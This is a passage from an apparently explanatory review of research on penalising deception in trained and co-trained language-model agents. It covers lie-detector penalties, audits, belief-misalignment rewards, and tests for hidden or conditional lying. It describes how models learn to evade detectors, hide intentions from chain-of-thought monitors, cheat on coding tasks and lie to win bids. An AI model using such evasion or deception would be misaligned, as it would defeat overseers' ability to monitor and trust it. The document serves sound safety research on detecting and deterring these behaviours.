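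Another version of the experiment partly supports this explanation. Here the reward model learned directly from the values 2, 1 and −1, which carry more information than noisy preferences. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Between those two detection rates, the trained model's deception rate fell from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest difference in recognition can fully explain such a large change in behaviour. This version also needed a better detector before the model became honest. If honesty depends on the reward model having too little data to learn which lies the detector misses, then more data or a more capable reward model could make the trained model lie again.

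### Random checks leave no pattern to learn

A developer could instead drop the detector and send randomly chosen answers to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave compared the costs, assuming a model that doesn't adapt to the detector. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. The developer needs about 3,000 expensive labels to find 300 lies, which are enough to train a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. That detector then flags 15,000 answers for review, bringing the total to 18,000 labels. Random checks with the same number of labels would cover only 15% of the answers. By the formula above, a lie would earn an average of 1.55 under random checks, which is more than the truth earns, and −0.4 with the detector.

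The comparison favours the detector mainly because the model isn't allowed to adapt. The threshold of one third does hold for random checks, because a learner can't find a kind of lie that they tend to miss. A designer could combine the two methods by also checking a random share of the messages that the detector doesn't flag. If that share were above one third, even a lie that always escaped the detector would earn less on average than telling the truth. A heavier penalty would require fewer checks. If a detected lie earned −8 instead of −1, checking just over a tenth of the unflagged messages would be enough.

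### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

Lies are easier to detect from the activations of larger models, but larger reward models may also be better at finding gaps in the detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested which effect was stronger by repeating the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using another on-policy method and holding the distance from the reference model roughly constant. With detectors that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest.

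This is encouraging, although the figure for the largest model comes from a single run. Hollinsworth and colleagues find that a trained model's deception depended about equally on its reward model and on how deceptive its reference model was. Larger reference models lied less to begin with, but the reward models for larger models favoured undetected lies at least as strongly as those for smaller models. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that the detector was harder for larger models to evade.

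The detectors were much less accurate on unfamiliar material. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on answers written by other models and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers. At the highest true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Detectors trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged over 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models, even when set to catch only 90% of lies. A detector trained on DolusChat was close to chance at recognising lies that models told without instructions to lie. Co-trained agents come up with their own lies, so a detector trained on scripted lies may miss many of them.

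False positives are especially harmful if nobody reviews the flagged messages. Both studies tried skipping this review and giving every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not it was true. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the original procedure, with undetected lies making up roughly 10% to 20% of answers when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, however, one model trained with a detector that caught about 95% of lies became much more deceptive. They suggest that penalising truthful answers may have given the model more information about what the detector responds to.

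A designer could also put the detector's score directly into the reward at every training step. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this because earlier experiments had trained language models to evade monitors of their activations. They also cite a more encouraging study, in which a strong enough reference penalty or detector penalty prevented such evasion.

### Penalising the effect of a message

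A penalty can depend on how a message affects the listener instead of how a classifier rates it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a language model to play a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Another language model estimated what the buyer believed about the house before and after the conversation. The penalty, called belief misalignment, is the increase in the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of messages the seller sent.

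For example, suppose a house has four features, and the buyer starts with a 50% belief in each, so the total distance from the truth is 2. If the seller convinces the buyer of one falsehood, the distance rises to 2.5. Each truth the buyer accepts lowers it by 0.5, and silence leaves it at 2. A seller trained to minimise the distance therefore has a reason to inform the buyer, which a penalty on false statements doesn't provide. But the seller can also offset a lie with truths. Three truths and one lie would bring the distance down to 1, a better score than silence, even if the lie concerned the one feature that decided the sale.

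Abdulhai and colleagues report a 77.6% reduction in deception, measured by the average score for belief misalignment rather than the number of lies. The score was 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 for the model they trained. They started from the base version, which scored 0.42, so training reduced the score by about 74%. The score correlated with human raters' judgments of deception at 0.79 over 60 conversations, higher than the four other measures they tested.

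The average task reward after the training was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model, although the paper says that the training did not significantly sacrifice performance. Simply fine-tuning the model on a filtered set of conversations reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the task reward at 0.52. The scores varied widely between conversations, so small differences may not mean much. Only the seller learned, while the buyer was a fixed language model with no instructions to be suspicious. The training method also assumed that the designer always knew the truth about the house.

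A shield intervenes before the agent learns a deceptive policy. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever the algorithm finds a policy that would earn more, it checks that policy for deception in every possible situation of the game, using the causal definition described earlier. The agent adopts the new policy only if it never deceives the partner.

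The paper compares this with a method that removes the agent's influence on its partner during training, so the agent can gain nothing by deceiving it. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game, where a weak army pretends to be strong. Honesty lowers the average payoff only slightly in this game, because the army is strong 90% of the time. Under the game's payoff rules, the honest policy averages 2.8 and the deceptive one 2.9.

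The methods gave different results in a second game, where the agent reports a number to a partner that bets on it. The agent earns a reward when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it would earn more if the partner bet wrongly. An agent trained without any influence on its partner learned nothing, because it could earn rewards only by influencing the partner. The shielded agent learned to report the number truthfully every time.

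These games have only a few possible situations, so the program could check them all. That would be impossible for agents that converse freely. The researchers also kept the partner's policy fixed. If the partner were learning too, the agent's policy might fail the check at one point in training and pass it at another without having changed, for example once a buyer had learned to discount a seller's exaggeration.

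### Spotting a tempting betrayal in Diplomacy

A detector can also consider what the sender stands to gain. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector for Diplomacy that uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is for each player. It compares what would happen if both players did what a message proposes with what would happen if one of them did something else. For each proposal, the detector calculates three quantities:

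- the *bait*, or how much the receiver would gain by following the proposal if the sender kept its side;
- the *switch*, or how much the receiver would lose if it followed the proposal and the sender betrayed it;
- the *edge*, or how much the sender would gain from the receiver's compliance while following its own plan.

A small neural network combines these values with the text of the message.

In a test on 1,000 messages between human players, the detector caught 19 of the 80 messages that their senders said were lies, and wrongly flagged one true message. A language model that judged the same messages caught more than half of the lies, but only about one in ten of the messages it flagged was a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to warn people about suspicious offers and did not train any agent against the detector.

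The detector would probably be too weak to use as a training penalty. It caught 24% of lies. Even if the agent never adapted, it would need to catch a third for honesty to earn a higher reward than lying under Cundy and Gleave's rewards. At a 24% detection rate, a detected lie would have to earn less than −2.2 instead of −1. Two thirds of the lies it missed contained no proposal that the software could extract, so training would leave many of those unpunished. The detector also partly measures temptation to betray rather than intention. The one true message it flagged came from a player who could have gained by betraying the receiver but kept the promise. Penalizing such messages would discourage an agent from making honest promises whenever it could gain by breaking them.

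### When the partners learn too

None of these experiments trained several agents against a lie detector while the agents also learned from one another. Cundy and Gleave trained a single model, without a partner, on labels that a formula had produced in advance. None of the earlier studies that Hollinsworth and colleagues review did this either. The effect on co-trained agents can therefore only be inferred, and several differences suggest that the penalty would be harder to get right.

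DPO was safer than GRPO because the model couldn't try out its own lies during training, but co-trained agents learn by trying things on one another. A designer could record a batch of their conversations, label them and train on them with DPO. Each new batch would include the agents' latest lies, though, so repeating the process would restore some of the exploration that made GRPO risky. Adding agents also makes it more likely that one of them finds a kind of lie the detector misses. If each of 20 sellers has an independent 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one seller does is 64%, and if the sellers share a policy, they all learn it.

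The reward for an undetected lie would also change during training, whereas Cundy and Gleave fixed it at 2. In the market, if buyers have become sceptical and accept only half of the claims that an item is good, lying about a bad item earns the seller an average of 3. A penalty of 5, with a detector that catches 70% of lies, takes away 3.5 on average, which is enough to make honesty the better choice. As the seller becomes more honest, buyers learn to trust it again, and a lie eventually earns the full 6, so the same penalty is too small. To avoid this, the designer would have to start with a penalty large enough to deter lies to a fully trusting buyer.

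Even then, the seller might find lies that the detector catches only 10% of the time. Only a penalty above 60 would deter those lies. With a false positive rate of 10%, a penalty of that size would cost an honest seller an average of 6 per sale, which is its entire income, so it would do as well by keeping quiet. Human review of flagged messages would protect honest sellers, but it would be expensive for large populations that exchange messages constantly.

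Partners that learn could also help. A buyer that keeps losing money will become more sceptical, which reduces the reward for the lies that the detector misses. But if those lies resemble honest messages closely enough to escape the detector, the buyer may not be able to tell them apart either, and may stop believing both.

The agents' language may also change during training. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the activations of the original model, which stayed fixed. This keeps an agent from escaping detection by changing its own activations, but the original model's activations reflect only the ordinary meanings of words. If a seller and a buyer start using "excellent" for an average item, the detector might flag a message that misleads nobody. It might also miss a lie told in a code the two agents had developed.

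The reference penalty has a similar limitation, because it requires an honest policy to stay close to and agents trained from scratch don't have one. The seller in the market could use a copy of its policy saved while it and the buyer still shared a reward. A strong penalty would then help preserve the honest convention, but it would also slow the seller's adjustment to changes in the buyer's behaviour unrelated to lying.

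In many simulations, the designer can penalise false statements of fact without a detector. In a simulated trade, for example, the program already records whether the seller's item was good, so it can check each claim against that record, and the agents have no classifier to evade. A detector is more useful for free-form conversation and for promises, where the record doesn't show what the agent intended. If the detector is kept out of training, the agents aren't trained to evade it, so it can still be used for later audits.

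In Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split game, a small model learned to lie to a trusting partner that didn't learn. Adding a detector penalty to the game would show whether the model stopped lying or switched to other lies. Repeating the experiment with a partner that learned would show how much the partner's adaptation changes the result.

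## Testing whether lying has stopped or become hidden

Suppose a seller lied in 30% of its messages before an intervention, and the designer now measures a lie rate of 1%. Four policies could produce that figure. An honest seller tells the truth whether or not anyone can catch it lying. A conditionally honest seller tells the truth only when it is likely to be punished for lying. An evasive seller still deceives buyers, but in ways the designer's check misses. A silent or vague seller rarely says anything that could be false, much as the evolved robots concealed food by switching off their lights.

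The designer can try to tell these sellers apart by changing one condition at a time. The seller's policy stays frozen during every test in the table except the last two.

| Test | Honest | Conditionally honest | Evasive | Silent or vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit against known facts | Few lies | Few lies | More lies than the training check found | Few lies, but few claims |
| Use a detector kept out of training | Few flags | Few flags | More flags than before | Few flags |
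| Introduce unfamiliar partners | No change | More lies to partners that can't punish | Lies continue | Still says little |
| Remove the sanction or record | No change | More lies | Little change | May start making claims |
| Announce a last round | No change | More lies in that round | Little change | Little change |
| Raise the gain from lying | No change | More lies above some gain | More lies of the kind the check misses | May start making false claims |
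| Continue training with the intervention | No change | No change while the sanction deters | Hidden lies spread | Still says little |
| Continue training without it | Lies appear slowly, if at all | Lies return quickly | Lies continue, perhaps less disguised | May start making claims |

These predictions follow from the definitions of the four outcomes. None of the experiments described so far ran the full sequence of tests on co-trained agents, although several ran one of the tests or something close to it. A real agent may also show more than one outcome, for example by being honest about an item's age but vague about rival buyers.

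Each test needs a comparison. An honest seller may make more mistakes because a test puts it in an unfamiliar situation, so the designer should give the same test to sellers trained without the intervention. A harmless change of the same size is another useful comparison. For example, if the test adds the message "this is the last round", some sellers should instead see "this is round seven". The designer should run each test on a fresh copy of the agent, with its memory cleared, so that one test doesn't influence the next.

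### How many promises to audit

An audit compares a sample of messages with the facts the simulator recorded, or with what the agent planned when it made a promise. The designer can audit old logs, so the agent has no chance to behave better because of the audit.

Rare lies are easy to miss. If an agent breaks a share *p* of its promises, the chance that *n* independently chosen promises include no broken one is

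(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent breaks 0.2% of its promises, an audit of 300 promises has a 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%, chance of finding no broken ones. The designer would need to check about 1,500 promises for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An agent that broke 1% of its promises would pass the 300-promise audit only about 5% of the time, so a clean result still makes a rate above 1% unlikely.

The formula assumes that promises are independent samples, but lies tend to cluster in particular games, agents and training runs. Two of Piche and colleagues' eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour. If a quarter of all runs ended that way, a designer who checked three runs would have a 42% chance of including no greedy ones, however many messages they read from each. An audit of a training method therefore has to cover many runs, even if that means reading fewer messages from each.

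Testing should also concentrate on the moments when a lie would gain the most. The Diplomacy agent that kept 99.8% of its contracts broke the rest when doing so was most likely to win it the game. Suppose another agent makes 100,000 promises and breaks 200, including 150 of the 2,000 with the most at stake. It breaks 7.5% of these high-stakes promises but only about one in 2,000 of the others, so checking 39 high-stakes promises gives a 95% chance of finding a breach.

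To find the high-stakes moments, the designer can run copies of the game forward from each promise and estimate how much the agent would gain by breaking it. These estimates may be wrong, so part of the audit should stay random. To get an overall breach rate, the designer also has to weight each group's rate by its share of all promises, because pooling the two samples would make the agent look much less honest than it is. In the example, 2% of promises have a breach rate of 7.5% and the other 98% have a rate of 0.05%, which gives the original 0.2%.

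Like the baseline, the audit should cover silent rounds and how informative the messages are. Even a thorough audit can't distinguish an honest agent from a conditionally honest one if both faced the same sanctions when they produced the logs.

### Keeping one check out of training

Checking every message in a free-form conversation by hand is slow, so the designer can use a second lie detector that had no influence on the agent's rewards. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, 100 of them lies, and has learned to evade the training detector, which now catches only 10. A second detector, built from different examples, catches 60. If each wrongly flags 1% of the 900 truthful messages, the first detector flags 19 messages in total and the second flags 69. The gap suggests evasion, and the designer can confirm it by checking the flagged messages against the facts. If both detectors miss the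 same lies, there's no gap, so a low count from the second doesn't establish honesty.

The designer should report both how many lies the agent told and how many the detector missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a fall in undetected lies can mean that a model became more honest or that its lies became easier to detect. If 5% of an agent's messages are undetected lies, the agent may have lied in 20% of its messages and escaped detection in a quarter of those, or lied in 5% and escaped detection every time.

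It is hard to know how well the second detector works on lies an agent has learned for itself. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Lies that came from prompts were easier to detect in larger models, but detectors could do substantially worse on models that had been trained to lie. None of the models had been trained against the detectors.

A detector can also score too well if the lies used to test it are unusually easy to catch. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models trained to lie often admit it when asked. Further training can stop them from confessing, but then it is hard to verify that they believe anything other than what they say. One suggestion is to study beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. In the market, for example, the designer could let the seller buy an item at the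 same price for its own use. A seller that calls an item "good" but declines to buy it probably knows that it is bad.

Another possible check is to read the reasoning that many language-model agents write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this reasoning may contain information that training rewards a model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The written reasoning doesn't include everything that produces an answer, so finding no plan to lie is weaker evidence than finding one.

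The reasoning also becomes less useful as a check once training penalises it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that cheated on coding tasks and often stated their intention to do so. Penalising those statements didn't stop most of the cheating, and it led the models to hide their intentions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning.

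A check can influence training by accident. OpenAI has reported that graders received the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. All this evidence comes from models trained without other agents learning alongside them.

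The designer can also undermine a separate check by retraining until an agent passes it. Suppose 5% of training runs produce an honest agent and the rest produce an evasive one. Every honest agent passes the check, and so does one evasive agent in ten. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 honest agents and 95 evasive ones pass, so the first agent to pass is evasive about two thirds of the time, even though the check never affected a reward. A designer who expects to try many versions therefore needs another check for the final one, preferably one that catches different lies.

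### Partners the agent has never met

Agents that learn together may be honest only with each other. To test this, the designer can pair a trained seller with buyers from separate training runs and with simple buyers written by hand. One of these simple buyers might believe everything, another nothing, and a third might refuse to deal with a seller after catching it lying. If the seller lies only to the buyer that believes everything, it has learned to recognise partners that don't punish lies.

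Other changes are harder to interpret. If a seller exaggerates every quality score by an amount that its training partners have learned to subtract, a new buyer will take the scores literally and pay too much. The seller lies as often as before, but its messages now cause false beliefs. If a seller instead uses "blue" as a private code for "good", a new buyer will learn nothing from an honest message. After some practice rounds, the new buyer should be able to interpret both kinds of message, as long as the seller keeps using them consistently.

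The result applies only to the kinds of partner tested. A seller that is honest with 20 new buyers may still cheat a buyer that is more trusting than any of them, or one that can't tell other buyers what happened.

### Taking away the reason to be honest

The most direct test for conditional honesty is to remove the punishment and let the agent know. The designer can tell a seller that buyers will no longer see its record, or pair it with buyers that visibly keep trading after they discover a lie. Yang and colleagues' language-model sellers showed conditional honesty when they went back to making false claims after a warning note was removed from the prompt.

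If lying doesn't increase when the sanction is removed, the seller may be honest, or its policy may have no way to respond to the change. If the sanction applied in every round of training, the seller never had a reason to learn to recognize its absence, so with its policy frozen it may keep telling the truth out of something like habit. Only further training can show whether that habit would last. For a sharper test, the designer can turn the sanction off in a random tenth of training rounds and signal to the agents when it is off. The agents can then learn the difference, but this may also teach agents that would otherwise have been honest throughout to be honest only when the sanction applies.

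Announcing a last round removes only the punishments that would come later. It should make a seller lie if the prospect of losing future trade had kept it honest, but not if an inspector can fine it immediately. Simply comparing the last round with earlier ones can mislead, because the seller's position may also have changed by then. A better method is to tell half of the sellers that round ten is the last and the other half that the game will go on. Both groups otherwise play under the same conditions, so a higher lie rate in the first group must come from the announcement or from chance. The test is informative only if the agents have learned, from training or from general knowledge, what a last round means.

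Raising the gain from lying shows how much temptation an agent can withstand. In the market, suppose buyers discover one lie in three after paying, and the seller loses 24 each time. The expected loss per lie is 8, so lying about a bad item is unprofitable at the original price of 6 but profitable at 9. A buyer that trusts the seller would still pay 9 for a good item, because it is worth 10. If the seller tells the truth at prices of 6 and 7 but lies at 9, it is probably weighing the gain against the penalty.

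A seller that stays honest when a lie would gain it 9 may still lie when a single sale would gain it 50, enough to offset two punishments. The designer can therefore establish honesty only up to the largest gain tested. The tests should cover gains up to the largest the agent is likely to meet after deployment, and if possible well above it.

### Training for longer

Lying may return long after the designer has stopped checking for it. Some of Hutter's transparent learners cooperated almost perfectly at first and began to abandon cooperation only after a few hundred updates. Continuing to train with the intervention in place tests whether the agents eventually find a lie that the training check misses. The designer should also repeat the fact audit at regular points, because the training check will detect fewer and fewer lies if the agents are learning to evade it.

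The evidence on how longer training affects such checks is limited. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models didn't appear to make their reasoning meaningfully less useful for monitoring. That is encouraging for checks that aren't used in the reward, but these models didn't learn alongside partners that adapted to their behaviour.

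A harder test is to continue training without the intervention. An increase in lying doesn't show that the agent was secretly dishonest, because training is rewarding lies again. The speed of the increase is more informative. The designer can compare the treated seller with one that learned the market under a shared reward and never learned to lie. If the treated seller returns to its old lie rate after 200 updates and the other seller takes 5,000 to reach that rate, the intervention probably suppressed the deceptive policy without removing much of it. If both take about 5,000 updates, little of that policy seems to have survived, but the designer still has to keep the intervention running to prevent lying from returning.

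### Does honesty transfer to new tasks?

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Evolving Deception* that honest strategies transfer worse than deceptive ones. If that is generally true, an agent that learned honesty on its training tasks could lose to deceptive rivals on other tasks, and further adaptation would push it towards lying.

In each of 50 scenarios, two language models bid for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private profile listing its real costs, skills and limits. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can do the work for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can truthfully offer to meet both the budget and the deadline. GPT-4o plays the client and picks a winner from the bidders' statements alone. It also audits the bids by comparing each statement with the bidder's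 private profile.

Only one of the two bidders adapts, and it does so once, by rewriting its own instructions. Its weights are not trained. After a session, the model reads what happened, considers why it won or lost, and writes a new strategy. Under neutral adaptation, it can change its approach as it likes. Under honesty-guided adaptation, it is told not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation". Under deception-guided adaptation, it is encouraged to use deceptive tactics.

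The largest comparison covers six models and all 50 scenarios under neutral adaptation. The table gives the results when the prompt didn't mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Turns with a deceptive claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8%, 44% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4%, 20% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 44%, 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 64%, 78% |
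| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 54%, 70% |

Every model won more often and deceived in more of its turns after adapting. But the bidders already lied in most sessions before they adapted. The share of sessions in which a model told at least one lie rose from between 84% and 94% to between 90% and 98%.

The starting figures are also difficult to interpret. They are identical to the paper's results for single-message bidding, where the share of turns containing a lie should equal the share of sessions containing one, but Qwen's figures are 52% and 88%. Both bidders also won very rarely in this format, although the client had instructions to choose one of them. If the adapted bidders had five turns, as in the paper's description of the algorithm, the longer format could explain part of the improvement. Win rates also depended heavily on the opponent. Without any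 adaptation, Kimi won 66% of contracts against Qwen and 6% against DeepSeek in multi-turn bidding with permission to lie.

The claim about transfer comes from a smaller experiment with Gemini, Qwen and Kimi on ten scenarios, in which the prompt explicitly allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves. Each bidder adapted in one scenario and then used its new strategy in the other nine. Gemini and Qwen won all the new contracts with deception-guided strategies. Qwen won 67% with its honesty-guided strategy, and bidders that hadn't adapted won between 11% and 22%.

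On nine tasks, 67% means six wins and 100% means nine. If the two strategies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, counting each task once. Ying and colleagues repeated the runs three times, which makes the result for each task more reliable but doesn't add tasks. They write in their summary that honest strategies often collapse outside their original setting, yet Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won at least three times as often on new tasks as the unadapted bidders did.

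It's also doubtful that the experiment tested honest strategies. Under honesty-guided adaptation, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 under neutral adaptation, although they made them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra rhetorical effort needed to win honestly, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The bidders' main prompt still allowed them to lie, which may have outweighed the advice to be honest. Qwen seems to have followed the advice better, with 90% of its reflections classified as decisions to stop deceiving, compared with 60% of Kimi's. In another 30% of its reflections, Kimi chose to deceive.

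Lies may transfer well in this arena because a bidder can use the same strategy everywhere, promising whatever the client asked for. The client judges bidders partly on whether they explicitly promise to meet its requirements, and it never finds out whether they could. An honest bidder has to find a real advantage in each new profile, and sometimes it has none. Such promises would do badly against a client that checked delivery dates or shared its experience with other clients. The honesty-guided prompt warned about a loss of reputation, but the arena does not track reputations.

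Using GPT-4o as the auditor seems to be a smaller problem. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions, and the auditor largely agreed with them about which turns were deceptive (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o's choice of winner matched the experts' in 96% of cases. But the experts, like GPT-4o, chose from the transcripts, so this doesn't show whom a client would hire after being cheated once, and the simulated client never learned from its mistakes.

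Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once most agents use it. One bidder revising its strategy once can't show this. To test stability, they would have to let both bidders and the client adapt over many rounds, then introduce a few honest bidders and see whether honesty spreads.

Self-reports can miss deception in agents that have been encouraged to deceive. Ying and colleagues had the bidders assess their own statements and compared the answers with the auditor's. After neutral or honesty-guided adaptation, the bidders acknowledged every deception that the auditor found. After deception-guided adaptation, Gemini acknowledged only 67% and Qwen 70%, although neither labelled any honest statement as deceptive.
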